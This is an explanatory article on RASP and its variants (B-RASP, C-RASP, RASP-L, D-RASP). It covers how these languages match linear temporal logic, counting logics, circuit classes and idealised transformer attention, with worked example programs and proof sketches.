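# RASP variants and the logics and circuit classes they match

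## What is RASP, and what is an exact correspondence?

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced it. Researchers already used finite automata as an abstract model of recurrent networks, but transformers had no counterpart. A RASP program takes a string and computes one value per position in a fixed number of steps, with no loops that depend on the input. One can tell from the program how many layers and attention heads are enough for the task.

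Later researchers defined variants of RASP with fewer or different operations in order to prove things about them. Two of these, Boolean RASP (B-RASP) and counting RASP (C-RASP), recognise exactly the same sets of strings as certain idealised transformers and certain temporal logics. Researchers can therefore restate questions about what attention can compute as questions about logical formulas, about which logicians have already proved many theorems.

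### What a transformer layer does

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, part of a word or a single character) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vectors at all positions at once. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position i, it computes a score for every visible position j, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the "value" vectors at those positions. In a standard transformer, the score is the dot product of a "query" vector computed at i and a "key" vector computed at j. A layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same parameters at every position.

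The mask determines which positions are visible. Models in the GPT family use future masking, under which a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Strict future masking also excludes the position itself, and this changes what some idealised transformers can compute.

Theoretical papers differ most in how they turn scores into weights. Suppose the last position of the string `aba` can attend to all three positions, the scores are 2, 0 and 2 (the head scores a's higher), and the values are the numbers 10, 20 and 60.

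- Unique-hard attention takes one highest-scoring position and breaks ties to the left or to the right. The result is 10 with leftmost and 60 with rightmost tie-breaking.
- Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among all the highest-scoring positions, which gives (10 + 60)/2 = 35.
- Softmax attention, the kind in actual use, gives position j the weight e^s(j) divided by the sum of e^s(k) over all visible k. The weights are about 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468, and the result is about 34.05.

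Average-hard attention is the low-temperature limit of softmax attention. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, explains that the softmax weights approach the average-hard ones as all the scores are multiplied by a larger and larger constant. Without this scaling, the two can nearly agree on three tokens but differ greatly on long strings. If a string of n tokens has two a's with score 2 and the rest are b's with score 0, the a's together receive 2e²/(2e² + n − 2) of the softmax weight, which is 94 percent for n = 3 and about 1.5 percent for n = 1000. Some theorists therefore multiply the scores by log n, as *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) does. The a's then receive 2n²/(2n² + n − 2) of the weight, which tends to 1 as n grows.

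### The original language

A RASP program works with sequences of length n and n-by-n tables of true/false values. It starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (0, 1, …, n − 1). Element-wise operations act on each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. For example, `indices + 1` turns [0, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3].

The operations `select` and `aggregate` together act as an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a table with one row per query, marking the keys that satisfy the condition for that query. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the condition that the key is less than the query, the first row marks one position, the second two and the third all three. `aggregate` then averages the numbers at the marked positions in each row, so [10, 20, 30] becomes [10, 15, 20].

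A program that counts how often each token occurs in the string takes two lines:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
hist = selector_width(same_tok);
```

The first line marks, for each position, all the positions that hold the same token. The second counts the marks for each position. On "hello" the output is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], because l appears twice and every other letter appears once.

Counting takes more steps than the code shows, because attention returns averages, not totals. Weiss and colleagues solve this with a special token at the start of the string. The head attends to that token along with the selected positions, and averages a sequence that is 1 at the special token and 0 everywhere else. With c selected positions, the average is 1/(c + 1), and a feed-forward step can recover c from it. For an l in "hello", the average is 1/3, so c is 2.

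When a RASP program is turned into a transformer architecture, each `aggregate` becomes a head in a layer after everything it depends on. Element-wise operations go into the feed-forward part of the earliest layer that has their inputs. The histogram program, with the special token, needs one layer and one head. Weiss and colleagues tested these size predictions on eight tasks by training four transformers of the predicted size on each. The best of the four passed 99.5 percent accuracy on seven of the tasks. With one layer removed, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent on string reversal, but only from 99.8 to 99.0 percent on sorting. The smaller sorting networks apparently used another algorithm, which takes advantage of the small alphabet by counting each symbol. A RASP program therefore gives a sufficient size for a task, but a different program may need a smaller one.

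### Why a RASP program proves little about a standard transformer

That evidence is experimental and hard to turn into a theorem, because RASP allows more than a real layer can do. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, name three assumptions that make a proof difficult.

The condition in a `select` may be any predicate of two values, such as x = y or x < y. A real attention head can compare values only through a dot product of two fixed-size vectors, which may not be able to reproduce a given predicate.

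Original RASP allows element-wise operations to compute any computable function. The usual justification is that feed-forward networks can approximate any continuous function, but the approximation is not exact and may require a very large network. The assumption also makes the language useless for proving limits, because original RASP, taken literally, can recognise every decidable language with two heads and one feed-forward step. Given a string of 0s and 1s, one head averages a sequence that holds 2^i at each index i where the token is 1, and 0 elsewhere. A second head computes the length. Multiplying the average by the length gives a whole number whose binary digits are the input string, so a single element-wise function can then decide anything about the string that any computer could decide.

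The third assumption is average-hard attention. Softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, and average-hard attention never gives two positions unequal weights above zero. In 2024, Yang and Chiang wrote, nobody knew whether either kind could simulate the other, so a construction for one did not carry over. (Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, does produce standard transformer parameters from a subset of RASP, though only up to a maximum string length and with approximate element-wise functions.)

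The dialects repair these faults by giving operations up. To say what remains, one needs a common measure of power.

### Languages and logics

That measure is the *language*, which in this field means a set of strings over a finite alphabet. A program or a transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string. In most papers, the output at the last position determines whether the string is accepted. Strings can be of any length because a cap would make every language finite, and most of the distinctions below would disappear.

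A language is regular if it can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the string once from left to right. The star-free languages are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement, without the repetition operator `*`. The language `(ab)*`, any number of copies of ab, is star-free even though this expression uses `*`, because it can also be defined as the strings that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The language `(aa)*`, strings of a's of even length, is regular but not star-free. Its automaton must alternate between two states as it reads the a's, and automata for star-free languages never need this kind of periodic counting.

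First-order logic over strings describes the same class. Its variables stand for positions, Q_a(x) means that position x holds an a, and x < y means that x comes before y. The formula ∀x ∀y (Q_a(x) ∧ Q_b(y) → x < y) defines `a*b*`, the strings in which every a precedes every b.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) also defines this class, without using variables. An LTL formula is true or false at a position in a string, and it defines the set of strings at whose last position it is true. "φ since ψ" holds at a position if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between. "Until" is defined the same way, but with later positions. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives the example Q_# ∧ (Q_b since Q_#), which defines the strings that end with a #, then any number of b's, then another #. The string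 `a#bb#` satisfies it and `#ba#` does not. Star-free expressions, first-order logic with order and LTL define exactly the same languages, by theorems from 1968 and 1971.

Unlike these three, past temporal logic with counting, written TL[#] (or K_t[#] in the 2024 paper), can compare quantities. It replaces "since" and "until" with the counting term #[φ], the number of positions up to and including the current one at which φ holds. Formulas can add and compare these terms, so #[Q_0] < #[Q_1] is true at the last position of a string exactly when the string has more 1s than 0s. The formula φ may itself contain counting terms. First-order logic with majority quantifiers, FO(M), counts with the formula Mx φ(x) instead, which is true exactly when at least half of the positions satisfy φ. For example, Mx Q_1(x) defines the strings in which at least half the symbols are 1s.

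### Circuit classes

Complexity theorists sort languages by the circuits that recognise them. A circuit is a network of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. A transformer has the same number of layers for every input length, so the natural comparison is with circuits of constant depth.

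AC⁰ contains the languages that have circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. The language of strings with two adjacent 1s is in AC⁰, because a circuit can use one AND gate for each adjacent pair and one OR gate over all the results, which gives depth two at every input length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. Sorting and integer multiplication are in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. NC¹ restricts AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s is in NC¹, because a circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, which takes three rounds for eight bits.

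AC⁰ is strictly contained in TC⁰, and TC⁰ is contained in NC¹. Most theorists believe the second containment is also strict, but nobody has proved it. If it is strict, one regular language outside TC⁰ is the set of sequences of permutations of five objects that return every object to its original position when applied in order. A finite automaton can recognise this language by tracking the current arrangement.

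A circuit family has a separate circuit for each input length, so without further rules the choice of circuits could encode the answers to an undecidable problem. Theorists therefore often require uniformity, meaning that a machine with very limited resources can describe the circuit for inputs of length n.

### Four test languages

A handful of small languages serve as probes throughout the literature.

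| Language | Strings that belong | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | more 1s than 0s | `1101` | `1010` |
| PARITY | an odd number of 1s | `1011` | `1001` |
| Dyck-1 | correctly balanced brackets | `(()())` | `())(` |
| Flip-flop, `Σ*be*` over {a, b, e} | the last symbol other than e is b | `abee` | `bae` |

(Some papers define PARITY by an even number. All the classes discussed above stay the same when one swaps acceptance and rejection, so nothing depends on the choice.)

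PARITY is regular, since a two-state automaton recognizes it, but it is not star-free. Neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is in AC⁰, and Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) call them the classic examples of hard tasks for that class in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. Adding majority gates to AC⁰ circuits lets them compute both. For PARITY, a circuit can test for every odd k whether the string has at least k ones but not at least k + 1, and then combine the results with an OR gate.

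Dyck-1 is not regular, because its brackets can nest to any depth. A single TL[#] formula defines it: #[Q_(] = #[Q_)] ∧ #[ #[Q_)] > #[Q_(] ] = 0. The first half requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second half counts the positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones so far, and requires that count to be zero.

The flip-flop language behaves like a one-bit memory, in which a and b each write a value and e leaves it unchanged. LTL defines it by Q_b ∨ (Q_e ∧ (Q_e since Q_b)), but TL[#] cannot define it. Counting and remembering the latest event are separate abilities. B-RASP recognizes the flip-flop language but not MAJORITY or Dyck-1, while C-RASP recognizes those two but not the flip-flop language. Neither recognizes PARITY.

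### Bounds and exact correspondences

Most theorems about the power of transformers go in one direction only. An upper bound states that every language a given kind of transformer recognises lies in some class. For example, the survey by Strobl and colleagues describes a 2022 result that transformers with unique-hard attention and no mask recognise only languages in AC⁰, so they cannot recognise PARITY or MAJORITY. The bound does not establish that they can recognise any particular language in AC⁰, which has to be shown by constructing a transformer that does.

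A lower bound is a theorem that every language in a class has a transformer that recognises it. Yang and Chiang proved one for C-RASP by showing how to compile any C-RASP program into a softmax transformer with future masking. Such transformers can therefore recognise Dyck-1, since a C-RASP program can. The theorem does not establish which languages outside C-RASP they can recognise.

In an exact correspondence, the upper and lower bounds are the same class. Proving one requires translating programs into transformers and transformers into programs, preserving the set of accepted strings each way. Yang, Chiang and Angluin gave both translations for B-RASP. Unique-hard attention transformers with strict masking and no positional encodings (extra inputs that mark each token's position) recognise exactly the languages of B-RASP and of LTL, which are the star-free languages.

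In 2024, the translation from transformers to C-RASP programs worked only for transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits. The translation from programs to transformers used unlimited precision, so the two did not establish an exact match. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that C-RASP and TL[#] exactly match transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention, which grow with the length of the string. Programs with counts nested k deep correspond exactly to transformers with k layers.

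An exact correspondence only describes which strings a system can accept under some choice of parameters. Two systems can accept the same strings by different steps, and training may never find the parameters that a proof constructs. Evidence for the second problem comes from Altabaa and colleagues, who compared seven theories of transformer capability, including star-free languages and C-RASP, with the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that a task is easy.

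### The dialects

C-RASP has become "the standard formalism" for studying softmax transformers that generate text from left to right, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). Most other dialects serve narrower purposes. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) judged the original RASP "too expressive" and restricted it to RASP-L, which they used to predict which tasks a trained model can extend to longer inputs. In *Transformers as Transducers*, Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024) developed S-RASP to study functions that turn one string into another, such as reversing or duplicating parts of the input.

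The two newest dialects are C\*-RASP and D-RASP. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces C\*-RASP, which handles inputs whose alphabet grows with their length, as when longer plans mention objects that no shorter plan contained. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) designed D-RASP to translate trained transformers back into programs, so they kept softmax attention in the language. They present it in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*.

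| Dialect | Operations | Proved or proposed link to transformers |
|---|---|---|
| RASP (2021) | Averages over any selected positions; any element-wise function | Suggests how many layers and heads suffice; no equivalence with standard transformers |
| RASP-L (2023) | RASP with future masking, small bounded integers and no arithmetic on indices; adds minimum and maximum | Conjecture about length generalization |
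| B-RASP (2023) | True or false at each position; attention picks the leftmost or rightmost match | Exact: masked unique-hard attention, LTL |
| C-RASP (2024) | Counts earlier positions that satisfy a condition; adds and compares counts | Exact: TL[#], and fixed-precision transformers that do not round sums inside attention |
| S-RASP (2024) | B-RASP with position numbers and running sums | Lower bound: masked average-hard attention can simulate it |
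| C\*-RASP (2026) | C-RASP with a test for matching symbols from a growing alphabet | Guarantee of length generalization under an idealised model of training |
| D-RASP (2026) | Softmax-weighted averages of real-valued vectors | Exact translation of GPT-2-style transformers whose layer normalisation is linear; a rounded fragment equals C-RASP |

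## How does Boolean RASP match linear temporal logic?

Like the original RASP, B-RASP alternates position-wise steps with attention, but all its values are true or false. An attention step looks up a truth value at one position instead of averaging. Yang and colleagues use B-RASP as an intermediate step in their proof that LTL and unique-hard attention transformers are equivalent, because they found it more convenient to work with than either.

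### The definition

A B-RASP program runs on a non-empty string of n symbols. Its only data type is the Boolean vector, which holds 1 (true) or 0 (false) for each position. The program starts with one vector Q_σ for each symbol σ in the alphabet, where Q_σ(i) is 1 exactly when position i holds σ. It then computes a fixed list of further vectors, each from the ones before it.

A position-wise operation sets P(i) to a Boolean combination (using AND, OR and NOT) of earlier vectors at the same position i. An attention operation has this form:

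```
P(i) := ▶j [ M(i,j), S(i,j) ]  V(i,j) : D(i)
```

- The mask M determines which positions j are visible from i: all of them, only earlier ones (j < i) or only later ones (j > i).
- The score S is a Boolean combination of vectors at i and at j. A position either satisfies it or does not.
- The value V has the same form as the score and gives the result once the operation has selected a position.
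- The default D depends only on i and gives the result when no visible position satisfies the score.

The symbol ▶ selects the rightmost visible position that satisfies the score, and ◀ selects the leftmost. For example, in `▶j [j < i, 1] Q_a(j) : 0`, every position satisfies the score 1, so the operation selects the position immediately before i and returns 1 if that position holds an a. Position 1 has nothing before it, so it gets the default, 0. The program accepts the string if a designated output vector is 1 at position n.

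### A program for shallow brackets

Dyck-1 of depth 2 is the set of balanced bracket strings in which no pair sits inside more than one other pair. Full Dyck-1 is not regular, but this version is, since an automaton needs only three states to track a depth of 0, 1 or 2. Yang and colleagues recognise it in B-RASP by marking each bracket whose partner is right next to it, and then checking that the remaining brackets match one another. With descriptive names for the vectors, their program reads:

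```
prev_open(i)   := ▶j [j < i, 1] open(j) : 0
next_close(i)  := ◀j [j > i, 1] close(j) : 0
paired(i)      := (open(i) ∧ next_close(i)) ∨ (close(i) ∧ prev_open(i))
open_before(i) := ▶j [j < i, ¬paired(j)] open(j) : 0
close_after(i) := ◀j [j > i, ¬paired(j)] close(j) : 0
ok(i)          := paired(i) ∨ (open(i) ∧ close_after(i))
                            ∨ (close(i) ∧ open_before(i))
accept(i)      := ▶j [1, ¬ok(j)] 0 : 1
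```

The last line looks for a position anywhere in the string that is not ok. It returns 0 if it finds one, and otherwise the default, 1. On the string `(())(()())`, every position is ok:

```
              (  (  )  )  (  (  )  (  )  )
prev_open     0  1  1  0  0  1  1  0  1  0
next_close    0  1  1  0  0  1  0  1  1  0
paired        0  1  1  0  0  1  1  1  1  0
open_before   0  1  1  1  0  1  1  1  1  1
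close_after   1  1  1  0  1  1  1  1  1  0
ok            1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
accept        1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
```

On `())((()))(`, four positions fail:

```
              (  )  )  (  (  (  )  )  )  (
prev_open     0  1  0  0  1  1  1  0  0  0
next_close    1  1  0  0  0  1  1  1  0  0
paired        1  1  0  0  0  1  1  0  0  0
open_before   0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  0  0
close_after   1  1  0  0  1  1  1  1  0  0
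ok            1  1  0  0  1  1  1  1  0  0
accept        0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0
```

The closing bracket at position 3 and the opening bracket at position 10 have no match. Positions 4 and 9 match, but they are the outer pair of `((()))`, which is three deep. The check fails at position 4 because the next unpaired bracket is also an opening one.

The same technique handles any fixed depth and any number of bracket types. This contradicts a theorem in a 2021 paper by Yao and colleagues. Yang and colleagues report that one of that paper's authors told them a lemma used in the theorem's proof is false.

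### From "since" to attention

The translation from LTL to B-RASP works from the inside of a formula outwards and gives every subformula its own Boolean vector. The atomic formula Q_a is already an initial vector, and AND, OR and NOT are position-wise operations. That leaves the temporal operators. For "φ since ψ", the program needs a single attention operation:

```
P(i) := ▶j [ j < i, ¬φ(j) ∨ ψ(j) ]  ψ(j) : 0
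```

To compute "φ since ψ" at position i, Boolean RASP attends to the latest earlier position j where φ fails or ψ holds, and returns the truth value of ψ there. By the choice of j, every position between j and i satisfies φ but not ψ. If ψ holds at j, φ has held ever since, so the formula is true at i. If ψ does not hold at j, then φ fails there. The formula is then false, because ψ holds nowhere between j and i, and any earlier occurrence of ψ is followed by the failure of φ at j. If no such j exists, ψ has never held before i, so the default value of 0 is correct.

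To evaluate "Q_b since Q_#" at the last position of `a#bb#`, the operation skips the two b's, stops at the first #, and returns 1. In `#ba#`, it stops at the a and returns 0. "Until" works the same way with ◀ and later positions.

### From attention to "since"

In the other direction, the easy case is an attention operation whose score and value depend only on the attended position j. With ▶ and a mask that allows earlier positions, it becomes this formula:

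```
(¬S since (S ∧ V)) ∨ (¬(1 since S) ∧ D)
```

The left half is true if some earlier position satisfies both S and V and no position between it and the current one satisfies S, which makes it the position the operation would select. The right half covers the default. It is true if no earlier position satisfies S and the current one satisfies D. For `prev_open`, S is always true and D always false, so the formula reduces to "0 since open". Because nothing satisfies 0, the opening bracket must be immediately before the current position. Similar formulas cover the other masks and ◀, using "until" for later positions.

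General B-RASP operations also allow the score and value to depend on the attending position i. An LTL formula inside "since" has no access to i, so the translation must first remove this dependence. This is simple for the value V, because the program can look up each part of V that depends on j in a separate operation and then combine the results with the truth values at i.

For the score, Yang and colleagues split the operation into cases. Their associative recall program is a good illustration. Its input alternates letters and digits, as in `a3b2b1a2c1a1c3`, and for each digit it looks up the digit that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the same letter. (For the 1 in the last `a1`, it returns 2, because the previous a came before a 2.) Let P_a, P_b and P_c mark the positions that come right after an a, b or c. The score is then:

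```
(P_a(i) ∧ P_a(j)) ∨ (P_b(i) ∧ P_b(j)) ∨ (P_c(i) ∧ P_c(j))
```

Once the truth values of P_a(i), P_b(i) and P_c(i) are fixed, the score depends only on j. For example, if they are 1, 0 and 0, the score is P_a(j). The new program therefore runs a separate attention operation for each of the eight combinations, and a position-wise operation at i selects the result for the combination that holds there. A score that depends on k vectors at position i becomes 2^k attention operations, so the program may grow exponentially.

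No translation can avoid this growth in general. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) constructed B-RASP programs of polynomial size in n whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. The string is a table written row by row. Each row records one step of a machine that counts up in binary with 2^n digits, and each cell includes its column number in binary. To check a cell against the one above it, the program attends to the latest earlier cell with the same column number. The attention score compares i with j one bit at a time, so it stays short even though the table has exponentially many columns.

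If an LTL formula accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the formula. A formula equivalent to one of these programs must therefore have a size exponential in n. In the opposite direction, the same paper converts every LTL formula into a unique-hard attention transformer of only polynomial size.

### From programs to transformers

Yang and colleagues then match B-RASP to transformers with unique-hard attention, strict masking and no positional encodings. To turn a program into a transformer, they assign each of the program's Boolean vectors its own coordinate in the transformer's vector at each position. A symbol's embedding has a 1 in that symbol's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, which gives the program's initial Boolean vectors. The layers then fill in the remaining coordinates in program order.

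Feed-forward networks carry out the position-wise operations, since they can add, subtract and apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For truth values b₁ to b_m, NOT b₁ is 1 − b₁, and the AND of all m values is ReLU(b₁ + … + b_m − (m − 1)), which is 1 if all are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, one for each combination of inputs that makes it true. At most one of these ANDs is 1 at a time, so the network computes the OR by adding them.

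An attention head must compute the score as the dot product of a query vector from i and a key vector from j. In the associative recall program, the query is (P_a(i), P_b(i), P_c(i)) and the key is (P_a(j), P_b(j), P_c(j)). Their dot product is 1 if the same letter comes before both positions and 0 if not. For an arbitrary score S(i, j), the construction lists every combination of truth values at i and j that satisfies it, and splits each into a part about i and a part about j. Each combination gets one coordinate, which is 1 in the query if the i-part is true, 1 in the key if the j-part is true, and 0 otherwise. Since only one combination can be true at once, the dot product is 1 or 0 and equals S(i, j).

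Unlike a B-RASP lookup, hard attention always selects a highest-scoring position, even when every visible position scores 0 and the program should use its default. Yang and colleagues build a test for this case into the value. In the version by Bergsträßer and colleagues, the head copies the truth values at the selected position back to position i, where feed-forward layers check whether the score condition held and return V or D accordingly. Strict future masking hides every position from the first one, so the head returns a zero vector there. This leaves unchanged a pair of coordinates that any real lookup would have changed, and the network then uses the default.

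Layer normalisation, which standard transformers include, could interfere with this bookkeeping. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have means of 1/3 and 2/3, so normalisation would turn the 1 in their first coordinate into two different numbers. Yang and colleagues avoid this by storing each truth value in two coordinates, (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false. Half the coordinates are then always 1 and half are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1/2 for every input, and a fixed scale and shift can undo the normalisation exactly.

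### From transformers back to programs

A transformer computes with real numbers, while a B-RASP program has only a fixed number of truth values at each position. A transformer of this kind can still be translated back into B-RASP because any given one can produce only finitely many different vectors across inputs of all lengths.

Without positional encodings, the embedding at a position depends only on the symbol there, so a two-letter alphabet gives two possible vectors. In the first layer, the new vector at a position depends on its old vector and on the vector that the head selects, or on a zero vector if nothing is visible, so there are at most 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities. The next layer has at most 6 × 7 = 42, and the one after that 1,806. The number grows very fast with depth but doesn't depend on the length of the string. This bound would not hold for a head that averages, because the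 proportion of a's among the visible positions can take more values as the string gets longer.

The set of possible numbers is finite, so the program can encode each one in a fixed number of bits, with larger numbers getting larger codes. Any function on a finite set has a truth table, so Boolean formulas can reproduce the feed-forward networks, the values and the attention scores. Layer normalisation also acts on one position at a time and needs no special treatment.

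The program still has to find the highest-scoring position using yes/no conditions, which it does one bit at a time. It first checks whether any visible position has a score whose leading bit is 1. If so, it keeps only those positions as candidates. It then checks the next bit among the remaining candidates. After the last bit, the candidates are exactly the positions with the highest score, and ▶ or ◀ breaks any tie. Yang and colleagues also give a larger program that tests every possible score in parallel instead of going bit by bit.

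Going from a transformer to LTL by way of B-RASP can make the formula doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues reduce this to a single exponential by translating directly. For each possible vector at i and each vector that the head might select, they write a formula on this pattern:

```
lower since (selected ∧ ¬(1 since higher))
```

Here "selected" is true at positions that hold the vector in question, "lower" is true at positions that would score less than that vector, and "higher" is true at positions that would score more. The formula describes rightmost hard attention because every position after the selected one scores less and no position before it scores more.

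### Exactly the star-free languages

These translations, together with the older theorem that LTL defines the star-free languages, give the main result that B-RASP programs and unique-hard attention transformers with strict masking and no positional encodings both recognise exactly the star-free languages. Dyck-1 limited to any fixed depth is star-free, so one of these transformers recognises it.

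Yang and colleagues also give a second proof that goes from automata to B-RASP, which shows more directly what attention must do to recognise star-free languages. A finite automaton is counter-free if any input string that permutes a set of its states maps each state in the set to itself. The two-state automaton for PARITY is not counter-free, because reading a 1 swaps its states. Counter-free automata recognise exactly the star-free languages. By the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition theorem, a chain of much simpler automata can simulate any counter-free automaton. Each automaton in the chain reads the input and the states of the automata before it, and every symbol it reads either leaves its state unchanged or resets it to a fixed state.

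The flip-flop language has an automaton of this simple type, in which a and b reset the state and e leaves it unchanged. One attention operation can simulate the automaton by looking up the latest symbol that causes a reset. If there is none, the automaton is still in its starting state. A program can therefore recognize any star-free language with a fixed number of these lookups, where the results of earlier lookups can determine which positions count as resets in later ones.

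Future-masked attention with rightmost tie-breaking is also enough to recognise every star-free language. The bracket program uses ◀ with later positions, which a GPT-style model with future masking could not do. But by a 1980 theorem of temporal logic, "until" is unnecessary when a formula's truth value is read only at the last position. Any star-free language therefore has a formula that uses only "since", which translates into ▶ with earlier positions.

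For Dyck-1 of depth 2, one can write such a program by looking at doubled brackets. Starting from depth 0, the first `((` must take the depth to 2, and between doubled brackets the string only alternates between opening and closing. The next doubled bracket must then be `))`, which brings the depth back to 0. So a string belongs to the language exactly when it starts with `(`, ends with `)`, and its doubled brackets, if any, alternate between `((` and `))`, starting with `((` and ending with `))`. A program can check all of this by looking up the previous symbol and the latest earlier doubled bracket. For example, `(())(()())` is in the language because its doubled brackets are `((`, `))`, `((`, `))`, while `())((()))(` is not in the language because its first doubled bracket is `))`.

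The shortcut depends on reading the output only at the end. Strobl and colleagues use B-RASP to produce an output symbol at every position. One of their examples adds 1 to a binary number whose leading digit is on the left. A digit changes only if all the digits to its right are 1s, so the program has to look ahead.

### The case for hard attention, and the objection

Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all visible positions. Yang and colleagues describe unique-hard attention as a stepping stone, but argue that it may be more appropriate than it appears. Earlier researchers had often observed trained transformers concentrating their attention on very few positions, and in transformers trained on Dyck languages, the second layer had learned what was effectively unique-hard attention. Unique-hard attention also matches observed behaviour better than soft attention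 does on PARITY, which transformers do not learn in practice. A soft-attention transformer can compute PARITY with suitable parameters, while one with unique-hard attention cannot compute it at all. Some researchers have also built models with hard attention to make them easier to interpret or more efficient to run.

These arguments do not extend the theorems to softmax attention, and Yang and colleagues say their results do not apply to it. The clearest mismatch is MAJORITY, which is not star-free, but Altabaa and colleagues found that small softmax transformers learn it and still solve it on inputs longer than those in training.

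They also tested the rule that a task is easy for transformers if it is star-free and hard otherwise. When training and test inputs had the same length, the rule was right on 15 of 19 tasks, one fewer than C-RASP and more than the other five theories. On longer inputs it was right on only 10 of 16. It failed on bounded-depth Dyck-1, which is star-free, because transformers learned the task at the training lengths but did not generalize to longer strings. They did generalize on full Dyck-1, which should be hard under the rule. A short B-RASP program is therefore weak evidence that training a softmax transformer will produce a solution that works at every length.

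*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves a limit consistent with the failure on bounded brackets. It studies softmax transformers that use strict future masking, have no positional encodings, and round every number to fixed precision, including the sums inside attention. These transformers recognise only the languages that LTL can define with a single temporal operator, "φ held at some earlier position". With only this operator, LTL can express that an event happened but not that it was the latest one, and it cannot define Dyck-1 of depth 2.

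Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. At least one run reached 100 percent accuracy on each of the five languages within the predicted class, while the best run on Dyck-1 of depth 2, which is outside the class, reached 83.4 percent. These results closely match the prediction, but the proof may not explain them. It relies on rounding, which turns small attention weights into zeros on long strings, and the test strings were too short for that to happen. Training may instead have failed to find a solution for Dyck-1 of depth 2 that 32-bit numbers would have allowed.

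*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) uses another idealisation of soft attention, modelling the parts of a transformer as maps between finite sets. It proves that, under this idealisation, soft-attention transformers without positional encodings recognise only star-free languages. If the maps may be arbitrary, these transformers can recognise every star-free language.

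## Which details of attention change the matching logic?

Unique-hard attention matches full LTL only when a position cannot attend to itself, some heads break ties toward the nearest position, and the input carries no position numbers. Changing any of these conditions, or replacing hard attention with softmax, changes the class of languages. The resulting logics are mostly fragments of LTL, or LTL with extra facts about positions, and logicians had already studied many of them.

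### Strict and non-strict masking

Standard transformers use non-strict masking, which lets each position attend to itself. Strict masking prevents this, but the position loses nothing, because the residual connection (which adds a layer's input to its output) already carries its own vector forward. Hard attention can distinguish repeated symbols under strict masking but not under non-strict masking.

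Suppose positions 4 and 5 both hold an a, so they start with the same vector. Position 5 can attend to everything that position 4 can, plus one more copy of that vector. The extra copy cannot raise the highest score, so both positions select the same vector. Their vectors are therefore still equal after the layer, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

A language is stutter-invariant if doubling a symbol in place never changes whether a string belongs. Yang and colleagues proved that hard-attention transformers with only non-strict masking recognise exactly the stutter-invariant star-free languages. The proof uses a 1997 theorem about LTL with non-strict versions of "since" and "until". One stutter-invariant star-free language is `(a⁺b⁺)*`, where `⁺` means one or more copies. It contains the empty string and every string over {a, b} that begins with a and ends with b. The language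 `(ab)*` is star-free but not stutter-invariant, because `ab` belongs and `aab` does not.

Softmax attention has a similar problem at the start of a string. With non-strict masking, if a string begins with `bb`, the first position averages one copy of b's vector and the second averages two, so both get the same result. Li and Cotterell trained transformers to recognise strings that begin with `bb`. The best run reached 100 percent accuracy with strict masking and 95.8 percent with non-strict masking, and the average accuracies were 96.3 and 74.4 percent.

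A start token in front of the string removes the problem for softmax attention. If all scores are equal, the start token gets a weight of 1/2 at the first b and 1/3 at the second, so the two positions differ. The start token does not help hard attention, which still selects the same vector from both positions.

### Leftmost and rightmost ties

Under strict future masking, rightmost tie-breaking is enough for all of LTL. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, proved that leftmost tie-breaking alone gives a strictly weaker class. Rightmost attention can imitate a leftmost lookup in two steps:

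```
seen(i) := ▶j [ j < i, S(j) ]             1    : 0
P(i)    := ▶j [ j < i, S(j) ∧ ¬seen(j) ]  V(j) : D(i)
```

The first line marks every position that has an S somewhere before it. The first S is the only S without this mark, so the second line finds it.

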